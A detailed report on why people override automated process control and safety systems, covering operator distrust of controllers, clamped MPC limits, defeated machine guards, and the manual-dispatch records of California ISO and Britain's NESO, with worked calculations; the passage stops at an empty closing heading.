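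Finally, the loop may work properly but be unable to cope with a large disturbance. According to Nash, operators tend to take over critical or dangerous loops when these run close to a limit, or when the production rate changes a lot and the controller's settings are not adjusted to match. He adds that operators have long said they feel safer when they are in control.

Most controllers keep their setpoint equal to the measurement while they are in manual, so that the error is zero when the operator returns them to automatic. If engineers have not configured this, the controller starts with an old setpoint and may jolt the plant. An operator who tries automatic after a repair, sees the jolt and switches back to manual would reasonably conclude that the repair had failed. The cycle of distrust and disuse that Lee and See describe could continue in this way after the original fault is repaired.

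### From mode records to repairs

AIChE suggests that engineers first rank control loops by service factor, the share of time the controller is in use, to find those that need attention. In its example, three controllers have service factors of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, and the engineer starts with the one at 20 unless the plant needs it only for limited types of operation.

Time in manual doesn't distinguish one long override from many short ones. Two loops might each spend a tenth of the week in manual, one because operators switched it off for 17 hours during a pump repair and the other because they switched it off 50 times for 20 minutes each. The repeated switching suggests a recurring problem. Desborough and Miller note that control systems already record most of these changes in event logs, and some companies report operators' interventions as a measure of how well the controllers work.

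Loops that stay in automatic can still perform badly. To find them, engineers using AIChE's guide divide the standard deviation of the error by the controller's range, which lets them compare a temperature loop with a flow loop. Frequent setpoint changes are another sign, because operators may be making them to compensate for a slow controller. The guide also recommends talking to operators from several shifts, since each shift may handle the same problem differently.

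Desborough and Miller describe a typical sequence of events. A night operator changes a controller's tuning to suit maximum production, which is easier at night because the cooling water is colder. The day operator, who hasn't heard about the change, is trying to save energy. The controller sets off repeated alarms, so he runs it in manual for the rest of the shift. From the mode record alone, an engineer might conclude that the day operator distrusts the controller. The engineer would also need the tuning history and the alarm log to see what happened.

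Eastman's control engineers kept finding oscillating loops during other projects, most often because of worn or sticking valves, and realised that checking loops one at a time could take up the whole group's time. In 1999 they considered Honeywell's assessment service but judged it too expensive. The service could also only collect data automatically from Honeywell's control systems, and Eastman would have had to send out large amounts of process data. The engineers built their own system instead, and by January 2002 it recorded the tuning of more than 14,000 loops every day and assessed almost 9,000 every week.

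The system ranks loops by a performance score, not by time in manual. This suits a company where most loops in manual are idle, but it can miss a loop that operators have switched off because it works badly. Of the loops in automatic, the system rated 10 per cent poor and 31 per cent fair. Temperature loops did worst, with 59 per cent rated poor or fair.

Paulonis and Cox traced a problem in one reactor temperature loop to its valve. The loop's score of 35 in the ranking put it in the fair class, close to the boundary with poor at 40, which was not good enough for a loop on which the whole reactor depended. Week after week, the automatic analysis indicated faulty hardware, although one of the tests did not. A mechanic inspected the valve and found nothing obviously wrong, which Paulonis and Cox describe as typical even when a valve has a serious fault. A full test during the next shutdown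 showed that the signal had to change by about 8 per cent after each reversal before the valve followed. They recommended repairing the valve and adding a positioner, a device that corrects the valve's actual position.

The usual first response to a bad loop at Eastman had been to retune it, because retuning is quick and free. Paulonis and Cox found that this was usually not the best response. Their system therefore emails engineers a daily list of tuning changes, since each may be a sign of some other fault.

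In one area with about 400 active loops, staff repaired or replaced hardware on about 40 of them over almost two years. In the final year of this work, substandard production from control problems fell by 53 per cent, or 540,000 pounds. The standard deviation of the product's main specification fell by 38 per cent. These gains are large, but the company's engineers chose this area as an example, and there is no comparison with a similar area without repairs.

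Paulonis and Cox write that alarms and operator interventions typically decrease after such repairs. They do not report how long operators then left the repaired loops in automatic, which would be the most direct evidence that the repair had removed the reason for the override. Engineers can check whether a loop stays in automatic by plotting its mode alongside its measurements. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* reproduces such a plot from the chemical company BASF, covering about 140 hours at a feed evaporator before and after engineers changed the structure of the level and flow control.

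A control valve can be faulty without being the main cause of a loop's poor performance. Desborough and Miller describe a comparison at a refinery in Durban that tested the valves of seven problem loops. All seven failed the usual standard, which is that a valve should respond to within 1 per cent. But when staff resolved the problems, they found that the valve was limiting performance in only three of the loops, so replacing all seven valves would have left most of the problems in place.

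Several large companies have since adopted loop monitoring. The IEEE Control Systems Society's account, which has contributors from BASF and Saudi Aramco, lists more than 40,000 monitored loops at two BASF sites and about 15,000 at Saudi Aramco. Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016), in *The current state of control loop performance monitoring*, surveyed users to find out which of the many detection methods worked in industry. They point out that a company's organisation and its access to data can limit the use of monitoring, however good the method is. Paulonis and Cox similarly note that their own system brings little benefit unless somebody has the time and budget to act on the ranking.

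### Why operators clamp MPC or switch it off

Desborough and Miller estimate that as many as 30 per cent of MPC controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by clamping their limits. They give no sample for these figures. *Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, also describes both practices as not uncommon and notes that engineers or managers then have to explain why the controller is not delivering the expected benefits.

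Counts of loops in manual do not include model predictive control (MPC) controllers or guards that have been switched off. According to Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?*, staff who lose confidence in an MPC controller because its models are out of date may switch it off and leave the loops beneath it in automatic. The plant then has a loop service factor of 100 per cent but no working optimiser.

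Engineers can detect clamping from its cost. Suppose a controller is allowed to vary the heating of a distillation column between 40 and 60 units, the most profitable point is 57, and each unit up to that point is worth $200 an hour. If an operator narrows the range to between 49 and 51, the controller runs at 51 and the plant gives up $1,200 an hour, although the screen shows the controller as on. The profit from moving the limit by one more unit, here $200 an hour, is the limit's shadow cost. Desborough and Miller list it among the measures of whether operators are using a controller effectively. A high shadow cost helps engineers find limits to ask about, but the operator may have had a good reason for setting them.

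The controller may lack a limit that the operator knows about. Boder puts a missing constraint first among the reasons for switching off advanced control. In the column example, more heating might overload a condenser whose capacity is not in the model. Narrowing the range protects the condenser, but the lasting fix is to add the missing limit to the controller.

The trouble can also start in the loops that MPC relies on. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, reactor temperatures in a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil down with hydrogen, began to oscillate in 1998. The MPC controller for these temperatures was often at its limits, and the optimiser that maximised the feed could not run safely. Desborough and Miller report that an outside specialist found four key loops poorly tuned. Engineers retuned them, updated a small part of the MPC model and revised some temperature limits.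 The optimiser could then run again, and throughput rose. Retesting and redesigning the whole controller would have cost far more. According to AIChE, some of the benefit that companies attribute to advanced control comes from repairing the basic loops while they install it.

Other operators narrow the limits because they can't tell what the controller is doing. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) examined this problem with a cognitive task analysis, a study of the information and reasoning a job requires. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose problems or adjust it.

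A patent from the same period, *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), describes the difficulty in more detail. Each variable has a current value and several sets of limits, some set by engineers and some by operators. With a table, the operator has to work out from the numbers how close each variable is to each limit. Graphs of past values take up so much space that operators have to look at them one after another. A separate table lists the gains, the amounts by which each result changes when the controller moves each input. Operators need this table to predict the effect of changing a limit, but generally only engineers use it often.

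An operator using these screens can see that the controller is cutting the heating, but can't easily see that it is doing so to keep a pressure elsewhere below its limit. The move looks wrong, and the operator can prevent it by narrowing the range. This may cause another problem, because the controller then has one fewer input for holding the pressure down.

Guerlain and colleagues designed a display that lets operators see such relationships more directly, and concluded that good design could make advanced automation less complex to operate and easier to understand. The design in the patent is a grid, with the results along one side, the inputs along the other and the gains in the cells. A small gauge beside each variable shows its value in relation to its limits, and a symbol can show whether the controller is set to maximise or minimise it. Operators can select a variable and see its details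 without leaving the screen.

The patent also describes an indicator that compares the number of inputs still free to move with the number of results that are at a limit or have a fixed target. If the operator clamps two of a controller's five inputs, the controller can generally hold three results at their limits or targets, but not four. The indicator would warn the operator that further clamping leaves the controller unable to meet all its limits, which is hard to see from a column of numbers.

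Operators who understand a controller better might not always override it less. A clear display could show an operator that the controller is right, but it could also reveal an outdated model or a missing limit, which would give the operator a better reason to intervene. Better displays also did not end the difficulty of interpreting these controllers. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, by Siang, O'Connor and Gopaluni, one of them an engineer at a Canadian refinery, still describes a gap between academic progress on MPC and the everyday problems of the engineers and operators who interpret its solutions.

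### Defeated machine guards

The most detailed surveys of bypassed protection concern machine guards, mainly in factories. A guard may be a fence, a light barrier or a door with an interlock that stops the machine when the door opens. Workers defeat the interlock, for example, by bridging its contacts or leaving a spare key in the switch.

Germany's statutory accident insurers commissioned a study after investigations suggested that workers often deliberately tampered with protective devices on machines. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires. The first asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, for general estimates. For the second, inspectors recorded details of 202 actual cases that they discovered or that staff pointed out to them.

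On average, the 940 respondents estimated that workers had defeated almost 37 per cent of guards, permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower figure, just under a third. The insurers relied on these estimates after rejecting a full inspection as impractical, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies.

The insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*.

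| | 2006 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Main industries | Metalworking | Several, including chemicals |
| Estimated share defeated | Almost 37% of guards | 27.2% of machines |
| Most common reasons or tasks | Saving time, time pressure | Fault-finding, setting up, repair |

The earlier 37 per cent is a share of guards and the later 27 per cent is a share of machines, so the two figures do not show a fall of ten percentage points. If 100 machines have four guards each and workers defeat one guard on each of 27 machines, 27 per cent of the machines are affected but less than 7 per cent of the guards. An English press release by DGUV wrongly reports the 37 per cent as a share of machines. There is some other evidence of improvement, since 57 per cent of the later respondents thought that the practice had become less common over ten years and 19 per cent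 thought it had become more common. But the organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so people with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

In the chemical industry, the later estimate was 22.4 per cent of machines. Of these figures, this is the most relevant to process plants, but it concerns guards that protect people from moving parts and does not show how often chemical companies bypass the interlocks on their reactors.

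When Apfeld and colleagues asked for reasons, 43 per cent of the answers were about working faster, meeting deadlines or raising production. In the 202 cases, 58 per cent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not the main explanation. However, the inspectors recorded only machines with defeated guards, so the cases can't be used to tell whether newer machines were more or less likely to have them.

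The tasks in the later survey help to explain the time pressure. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63 per cent), setting up machines (52 per cent) and repairs (51 per cent). Workers doing these jobs often need to watch the machine move, but the guard stops it whenever the door is open. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes many defeated guards to machines that offer no safe way to do such work. In a summary of the original project, DGUV notes that some maintenance is impossible without a bypass. Similarly, the heater at Bayer was too small to satisfy the interlock. Stricter discipline would not make up for inadequate equipment in either case.

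In the later survey, 51 per cent of respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of a defeated guard, and only 17 per cent could rule it out. Respondents whose companies had tolerated defeated guards estimated that 33 per cent of machines had them, compared with 23 per cent among respondents whose companies had not. Tolerance may well encourage the practice, but the difference could also arise because respondents who look harder for defeated guards find both more of them and more supervisors who know about them. More than a fifth of respondents said that the manufacturer's staff had defeated a guard while installing or servicing a machine.

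### Rules for authorising, limiting and recording a bypass

Apfeld and colleagues explain that European law required machines to have guards that people could not easily bypass, and that a technical standard defined "easily" as by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a key or a coin. A 2005 draft amendment added spare keys and ordinary tools such as screwdrivers to the list.

Staff at process plants have to test and repair safety protection while the plant is running, so IEC 61511 allows a bypass if the company authorises and logs it, limits its duration and provides other protection in the meantime. For example, an operator might watch a second gauge, with instructions to close a valve by hand.

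A calculation shows how the time limit and the replacement depend on each other. Suppose that a protective function may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred, and that its own equipment fails on one in two hundred. Let *f* be the share of the year in which it is bypassed, and *r* the probability that the replacement fails. The function meets its target if

(1 − f) · 0.005 + f · r ≤ 0.01

With no replacement, r is 1 and f can be at most about 0.5 per cent, or 44 hours a year. If the replacement is an operator with a second gauge who fails one time in ten, the limit rises roughly tenfold, to about 5.3 per cent, or 461 hours. For a function with a target of one failure in a thousand demands and equipment that fails once in two thousand, the limit without a replacement is about 4.4 hours a year.

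These limits assume that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time, which was not true in Florida or at Formosa. A company that bypasses a function while working on the equipment that function protects should allow less time than the formula gives, or stop the equipment first. The limits also apply to the total bypass time for the year, so ten bypasses of eight hours each count as 80 hours, even though each might end within a single shift. HSE's inspectors become concerned about a bypassed emergency shutdown when the bypass lasts longer than one shift.

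Adding up the hours of bypass requires a log, which engineers can use much as they use the mode records of ordinary loops. A pressure trip that staff bypass every week may have a faulty sensor, or its limit may be too close to normal operating pressure. Recording the reason for each bypass helps engineers distinguish these problems from routine tests. But a bypass made with a spare key or an air hose may leave no electronic trace, so auditors also have to inspect the equipment and ask the people who use it.

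## Manual dispatch records in California and the software changes they led to

Eastman's engineers traced poor control loops to worn valves and repaired them. California's grid operator, California ISO (CAISO), has similarly changed its dispatch software to address the causes of manual overrides, and it has published records of both the overrides and the changes. In April 2009, it opened a market in which software schedules power stations, accounting for network limits at each location. The software did not cover everything the grid needed, so operators met the remaining needs through manual dispatch.

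### Three overrides and the reasons for them

One way operators override the software is by adding megawatts to its demand forecast or subtracting them. They can do this in each of the several runs the software makes as delivery approaches. According to CAISO's *Comments of the California Independent System Operator Corporation on Technical Workshops* (2015), one run produces 15-minute schedules from conditions 37.5 minutes ahead, and another produces 5-minute schedules from conditions 7.5 minutes ahead. CAISO's market monitors say operators adjust the forecast because the model's estimates of demand or supply may be wrong, for instance when power stations do not follow their schedules, or because they may want spare capacity that can raise its output quickly.

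An exceptional dispatch is an operator's instruction to a particular generator. CAISO attributes most of them to emergencies such as the sudden loss of a line, to planned line outages that the network model cannot fully represent, or to other limits of the software. Except in some emergencies, operators enter the instruction into the software, which then finds the cheapest schedule for everything else.

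Operators usually block a single instruction or a whole 5-minute solution because of bad measurements, computer system faults, or equipment that the software models poorly, such as pumped storage plants. Operators have blocked whole solutions since 2011, when California ISO's staff and market participants worried that prices known to be wrong were still reaching the market.

The record of an exceptional dispatch lists the generator and the reason. When operators adjust the forecast instead, the software selects which units run, so nobody can easily tell which of them would have stayed off without the adjustment.

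Operators also adjust the transmission limits in the software. CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment*, part of its monthly reporting, explains that they often do this because the flow the software calculates on a line differs from the actual flow.

### Why the software leaves constraints out

In its 2014 staff paper on operator-initiated commitments, FERC defined them as commitments that neither cleared the market on economic grounds nor were scheduled by the generator itself. FERC noted that the term does not imply that the action was inappropriate or unnecessary.

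Voltage is the standard example of a requirement that the software leaves out. FERC's *Price Formation in Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* (2014), the agenda for a workshop on operator actions, cites it as a constraint that current computational tools cannot fully account for. Voltage depends on reactive power, so a schedule that matches supply and demand in megawatts may still leave a town with low voltage. Operators often fix this by keeping a nearby generator running, even if its power is expensive.

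FERC's *Notice Inviting Post-Technical Workshop Comments* (2015) also listed constraints that protect the grid against the loss of one component followed by the loss of another. The number of cases adds to the difficulty. A network with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs. FERC considered such limitations partly inherent in the grid's complexity and did not expect anyone to remove them fully in the foreseeable future. CAISO added that it can't anticipate every constraint that might arise between the day-ahead schedule and real time.

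An override that keeps the grid secure can still distort prices. Suppose a market needs 1,000 megawatts and the last 100 come from a station offering power at $60 a megawatt-hour, while the next most expensive station in use offers $45. An operator then orders a $70 station to run at its minimum output of 100 megawatts to support voltage. The other stations now need to supply only 900 megawatts, so the price falls from $60 to $45. The $70 station loses $25 on every megawatt-hour and receives a separate payment, known as uplift, to cover the loss. FERC warns that operators who regularly commit more generation than necessary may artificially suppress prices in this way.

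Because the price is low, companies that might have built something to provide voltage support also don't see that it is needed. FERC's *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018), the rule that required operators across the country to publish their commitments, gives this as a reason for doing so. FERC first proposed publication within four hours of each commitment, but settled on monthly reports after companies raised concerns about confidential information and the work involved.

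### The programme of 2009 and 2010

In February 2009, shortly before California's new market opened, FERC ordered CAISO to report the frequency, volume, cost and causes of its exceptional dispatches, and to describe every 120 days what it was doing about them. A second order, in September 2009, let CAISO choose among new market products, better models and software changes, provided it stopped relying on exceptional dispatch in good time. CAISO's white paper *Exceptional Dispatch Review and Assessment* (June 2010) gives the fullest account of the work that followed.

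Each entry in the monthly reports gave the reason for the dispatch, its location, date and size, and its start and end times. A second, later version included the costs. CAISO set up a strike team to work on the problem, and in April 2010 it renamed the team the Operator Intervention Team and widened its remit to include adjustments to transmission limits.

The white paper lists 38 reason codes, each with the operational need, the limitation behind it and any remedy. The table below shows simplified versions of some of them.

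| Reason code | What the operator needed | Limitation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-217 and G-219 | Enough local units running to withstand a fault | Software | Add the requirement to the software |
| T-129 | Secure supply around Fresno | Network model | Upgrade lines and improve the model |
| Ramp rate | A unit positioned to change output quickly | Software | Model the ranges in which units cannot hold steady |
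| Load forecast uncertainty | Spare capacity, mainly in hot weather | Neither | Improve weather and demand forecasts |
| Reliability – fire | Protection against sudden events during fires | Neither | Let the market choose units first |
| Unit testing | A generator running for a test | Neither | None |

In this classification, CAISO attributed nine codes to limitations of the software, six to limitations of the network model, and 22 to neither, while one entry is unclear. The codes are also much more specific than PJM's three. An engineer who reads "voltage support" still has to find out where and why it was needed, whereas "G-217" identifies a written procedure whose requirements a programmer can look up.

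Some of the software changes corrected errors. A large generator takes time to reach its minimum stable output. Before July 2009, the software treated a unit as producing nothing until it was scheduled to reach that level, so operators had to correct the schedule by hand. Engineers changed the software to use the unit's measured output. They also improved the short-term demand forecast, which had not followed changes in the direction of demand well, and began to vary the amount of fast-acting reserve by the hour.

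Other overrides in the log were due to equipment that needed replacing, as with Eastman's valves, and the repairs did not involve software. Around Fresno, the utility replaced the parts that limited two transmission lines, which should have reduced the need for manual dispatch there. At Humboldt, in the north of the state, operators dispatched old generators by hand because frequent market instructions might have broken them. The remedy was a new power station, due that autumn.

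CAISO also considered creating new market products to pay generators for services that operators were obtaining by hand. It started with 26,567 records from nine months, merged repeated instructions into about 2,700 daily events, and removed those that a new product would not help or that existing and planned improvements would probably address. About 200 events remained, and CAISO concluded that new products were not warranted, although this depended on the planned improvements working. By 2015, CAISO was developing a product for flexible capacity, though by then it also had to prepare for much more solar power.

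### How two procedures became a constraint

Procedures G-217 and G-219 are the clearest example of how engineers can turn a repeated override into a software constraint. G-217 covered the area south of the Lugo substation in southern California, and G-219 covered Orange County. Both required a minimum amount of local generating capacity to be running, so that lines would not overload and voltage would hold if something failed. The software did not include this requirement, so operators picked units and ordered them to run before the day-ahead market calculation started.

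Between 1 and 26 July 2009, operators ordered an average of about six units a day for these procedures, and as many as 13. CAISO made two changes on 26 July. Operators would let the market run first and order a unit only if the market had not already scheduled it. Engineers also added the requirements to residual unit commitment, a later step of the day-ahead process that starts extra units if the main market has not scheduled enough. From 27 July, manual commitments for the two procedures fell almost to zero.

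In February 2010, engineers moved the requirement into the main day-ahead market as a "minimum online commitment" constraint. In simplified form, it is

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ ≥ R

where c is the capacity of each local unit, u is 1 if the unit runs and 0 if it does not, and R is the capacity that the procedure requires. The software looks for the cheapest schedule that satisfies this condition along with all the others.

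Suppose that R is 500 megawatts and the area has three units. Unit A has 300 megawatts and is cheap enough that the market will start it anyway. Unit B has 250 megawatts and would cost $20,000 more to run than it earns. Unit C has 400 megawatts and would cost $30,000 more to run than it earns. An operator who has to choose before seeing the bids might order B and C, at a cost of $50,000. The software uses the bids to determine that A will run, so it adds only B, at a cost of $20,000.

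On days when the requirement can't be met, the constraint lets the software fall short at a penalty, according to CAISO's *Technical Bulletin 2010-01-02* (2010). Engineers set the penalty to keep the software from accepting a shortfall while suitable units are available.

The new constraint and the new instruction to wait for the market took effect on the same day, so the record cannot be used to separate their effects. Waiting may have contributed a good deal to the decline. CAISO reports that manual commitments fell without a significant increase in the units that residual unit commitment started, which suggests that the main market often chose enough local units on its own and that some of the earlier manual orders had been unnecessary.

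CAISO extended the constraint to some equipment outages in April 2010 and to a San Diego procedure in May. It did not use the constraint for every outage. Engineers first had to consider the outage's length and complexity, whether they had time to analyse it, and which units could help. A requirement that recurs daily in the same place is much easier to write into software than one that arises at short notice and lasts an afternoon.

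The constraint made the record harder to study because, as CAISO acknowledged in 2015, the market results do not identify which units the software started because of it. When an operator ordered a unit for G-217, the log included the reason. The market results do not separate the software's decisions to start units for G-217 from its thousands of other scheduling decisions.

### Testing the 76 per cent fall

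The white paper's main result is a 76 per cent fall in the volume of exceptional dispatch between the second half of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010. The table lists this figure with other measures from CAISO. The last row averages the monthly totals.

| Measure | July–December 2009 | January–March 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per day | 6,077 MWh | 1,474 MWh | −76% |
| Share of load | 0.87% | 0.25% | −71% |
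| Exceptional dispatches per month | 756 | 249 | −67% |
| Uplift for exceptional dispatch, per month | $532,860 | $109,504 | −79% |
| Bid cost recovery for all units, per month | $6.97 million | $7.31 million | +5% |

The two periods cover different seasons. The first includes the hottest months and the autumn fire season, when operators have more reason to intervene. Dividing the volume by load accounts for lower consumption and still shows a 71 per cent drop, but it does not adjust for fires, heatwaves or the timing of maintenance. A comparison with the first quarter of 2009 would be fairer, but the new market had not yet opened then.

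The baseline of 0.87 per cent of load was also unusually high. CAISO calls it a "monthly average high", which is ambiguous. It seems to be an average over six months that include the September 2009 peak, rather than the figure for the highest month, because exceptional dispatch reached 1.95 per cent of load that September. If it is a simple average, the other five months averaged about 0.65 per cent, and the fall from that level to 0.25 per cent is 62 per cent.

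The change to G-217 and G-219 explains only part of the fall, because it took effect on 26 July, near the start of the baseline period. All the local generation procedures together accounted for 24 per cent of the nine-month volume, or about 300,000 megawatt-hours. Even if all of this came before the change, removing it would lower the baseline only to about 4,450 megawatt-hours a day, leaving a fall of 67 per cent. The later software changes, the season and the absence of another month like September must account for the rest, but these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

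The daily record around 26 July is better evidence that the changes worked. Manual commitments for the two procedures fell overnight from about six a day to almost none, too suddenly for the drop to be seasonal.

Even there, operators intervened less often, but the grid did not necessarily need less local generation. Many of the same units still ran, but the software now scheduled them. Their costs did not necessarily disappear. Generators receive bid cost recovery when the market price does not cover their costs, whether an operator or the software started them. As the table shows, these payments rose slightly while the uplift for exceptional dispatch fell. The total covers units across the state and also depends on fuel prices and demand, so it does not prove that the costs moved from one category to the other. Even so, the 79 per cent fall in uplift is not an equal fall in the cost of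 keeping the grid secure.

The improvement was still worthwhile because the software can compare more combinations of units than an operator can, and it accounts for the requirement when it schedules everything else. It also frees operators from a routine task.

CAISO found the log entries awkward to count, because a small instruction counts the same as a large one and an analyst has to decide whether one ten-hour dispatch equals ten one-hour dispatches. It stopped publishing graphs based on such counts and used megawatt-hours and share of load instead.

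### Exceptional dispatch in 2025

Energy from exceptional dispatch averaged 0.41 per cent of load in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024, according to California ISO's market monitors. The total energy rose by about 15 per cent, and the increase came from energy above minimum output. Energy from units that operators ordered to run at minimum output, often for voltage support, fell by about 15 per cent but still made up 59 per cent of the total.

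The monitors' report gives the growth in exceptional dispatch energy above minimum output as 28 per cent in one place and 145 per cent in another. Its other figures support the higher number. Of every 100 units of exceptional dispatch energy in 2025, 59 were at minimum output and 41 were above it. The growth rates of the separate parts imply 2024 figures of about 69 and 17 on the same scale, so energy above minimum output rose by roughly 140 per cent.

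The testing of new power plants was part of the reason. An owner has to test a plant before it enters commercial service. The plant does not yet submit bids, so the market software has no offer to accept, and an operator has to instruct it by exceptional dispatch. Testing was the main reason for instructions whose energy cost more than the market price, and energy from tests in this category rose by 103 per cent. A year in which companies build many plants will therefore have more overrides, even if operators trust the software as much as before.

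Another part of the increase was energy that would probably have been scheduled without any override. In the fourth quarter, the SunZia wind plants supplied more than 60 per cent of the exceptional dispatch energy above minimum output that was priced low enough to clear the market anyway. Such instructions add to the volume of exceptional dispatch but change the schedule very little.

The excess cost of exceptional dispatch fell from $8.7 million to $8.4 million, so it did not change in line with volume. The cost of starting units and running them at minimum output fell by $1.5 million, while the cost of energy priced above the market rose by about $1.3 million. The $8.4 million is about 0.1 per cent of the $8.45 billion spent on wholesale electricity for California ISO's area.

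Planned outages remain the hardest cause of manual dispatch to eliminate. They accounted for 68.5 per cent of the volume in January 2026, according to CAISO, compared with 15.9 per cent for unit testing and 8.7 per cent for voltage support. Transmission outages were also the largest category in the white paper, at 30 per cent. Sixteen years of software changes have not eliminated the problem, but these shares are not evidence that it has grown, because the monthly reports count volume differently from the annual one and the categories may have changed since 2010.

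### The larger override in the demand forecast

Adjustments to the demand forecast now exceed exceptional dispatch, once the largest override in California by volume. In 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to the forecast in the 15-minute market, and about 430 in the 5-minute market, for the hour from 6 to 7 in the evening, when solar output falls and demand stays high. Exceptional dispatch made up 0.41 per cent of load, an average of less than 100 megawatts over the year.

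The gap between the two adjustments is consistent with operators wanting capacity in reserve. When the 5-minute run uses a smaller forecast, some of the capacity scheduled in the 15-minute run remains unused and can respond if demand rises or a power station fails. California ISO's monitors point out that the practice is also one reason 15-minute prices exceed 5-minute prices in these hours. They describe the size and frequency of the 15-minute adjustments as an outlier among the areas that share the ISO's real-time market.

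These adjustments grew sharply from 2017, after the reforms to exceptional dispatch. The evening figure for 2025 was about 400 megawatts lower than in 2023 and 2024, but the highest morning average rose from about 70 megawatts in 2024 to about 770 in 2025. Most of these changes do not appear in exceptional dispatch records. The adjustments did not necessarily replace exceptional dispatch, since the growth of solar power also made mornings and evenings harder to manage.

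The software already has a product for this purpose, the flexible ramping product, which sets aside capacity that can change its output quickly, in amounts based on past forecast errors. In 2025 its upward price in the 15-minute market was above zero in only 0.4 per cent of intervals for the areas that passed a test of their own resources. A price of zero means the software could meet the requirement at no extra cost. Operators may have been adding capacity the grid did not need, or their adjustments may have created the surplus that kept the price at zero. The product's requirement also covered actual forecast errors less often than its target of 97.5 per cent, which gives operators some reason to want more capacity.

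Operators also blocked 12 per cent more instructions to start, stop or reconfigure units in California ISO's area than in 2024, and 33 per cent more 5-minute solutions. About 63 per cent of the blocked instructions were orders to shut a unit down. Operators may be more cautious about shutdowns because running a unit unnecessarily wastes some money, but a unit shut down by mistake may take hours to return to service. The monitors corrected an error in their method and warned that earlier reports may have overstated the number of blocked instructions, so a comparison with those reports could show a decrease that did not happen.

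California ISO is now replacing another forecast adjustment with a market product. In the day-ahead process, it can raise the demand forecast to allow for uncertainty. In 2025 it made no such adjustment on 52 per cent of days, and it made one large enough to cover 97.5 per cent of expected errors on only 4 per cent of days. With the new product, imbalance reserve, California ISO buys capacity for the same uncertainty. The product is part of the extended day-ahead market that opened in May 2026. It initially covers 90 per cent of expected errors, and California ISO will then consider raising this to 97.5 per cent for every hour.

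California ISO's market monitors use the record of past adjustments to argue that the new requirement may be much too high in most hours. Operators chose the largest margin on about one day in 25, while a fixed rule would apply it every day. The record gives the designers a reason to let the requirement vary with conditions, as the adjustment did. It does not prove that the operators' choices were right, because a year without a severe shortage is weak evidence about rare events.

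## Why British control engineers pass over cheaper power units

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, publishes how often its control room passes over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one. Unlike California ISO's records, which start from an operator's instruction, the British record starts from prices, so analysts have to work out whether an engineer, a program or a physical limit caused the choice.

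### The battery owners' complaint

NESO corrects differences between supply and demand through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. An hour before delivery, each power station or battery fixes its planned output. It also submits offers (prices for raising its output) and bids (prices for lowering it). The control room does not always accept the cheapest first, because price is not all that matters.

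Battery owners complained that the grid operator often passed them over for more expensive gas plants. In an open letter, the Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, put the average skip rate of large batteries at 80 per cent between November 2022 and May 2023 (LCP Delta, *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report*, 2024). In September 2024, a group of developers wrote to the government and the grid operator that skips at network bottlenecks were holding back investment and raising bills (Green, *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*, 2024). One owner told LCP Delta, a consultancy the grid operator had hired, that its battery had stood idle for up to two years.

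NESO accepted much of this. In December 2024 it acknowledged that its older systems had hindered its use of storage, and it began publishing skip rates daily.

### Calculating a skip rate

Suppose eleven offers of one megawatt-hour each are available, numbered from cheapest (1) to most expensive (11). The control room accepts offers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It could have obtained the same five megawatt-hours more cheaply from offers 1 to 5, so it skipped offers 3 and 4. The skip rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. NESO calculates this rate for every five-minute period, separately for bids and offers.

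The battery industry's earlier figures used a different calculation, which counted every offer cheaper than the most expensive one accepted. In the example, that would add offers 7 and 8 to the skips, although the grid did not need them. LCP Delta applied both definitions to the first seven months of 2024 and found that the skip rate for offers was 84 per cent under the older definition and 67 per cent under the newer one.

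NESO then removes, in stages, the volumes that its balancing engineers could not have used. The *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out these stages. NESO added stage 6 later. The volumes in the table come from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) and appear to cover 2025. The last column divides skipped volume by accepted volume.

| Stage | What NESO removes | Accepted, GWh | Skipped, GWh | Skip rate |
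|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 | 14,500 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which cannot order more wind | 22,600 | 12,200 | 54% |
| 2 | Units needing very long notice or affected by network constraints | 12,300 | 6,600 | 54% |
| 3 | Other actions taken for the network's sake | 8,900 | 4,300 | 48% |
| 4 | Reversals of earlier instructions | 8,900 | 4,200 | 47% |
| 5 | Units needing more than half an hour's notice | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
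| 6 | Units providing or preparing for frequency response | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |

By stage 6, NESO has excluded about nine-tenths of the apparent skips. Many of those were unavoidable, but not necessarily all. NESO leaves out the actions it takes to manage network constraints, such as the limit on power flowing out of Scotland on a windy day, without checking whether it chose the cheapest ones. The developers' 2024 letter complained about those skips, which the headline rate doesn't count. NESO has since designed a separate measure for them.

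### Two official rates for the same skips

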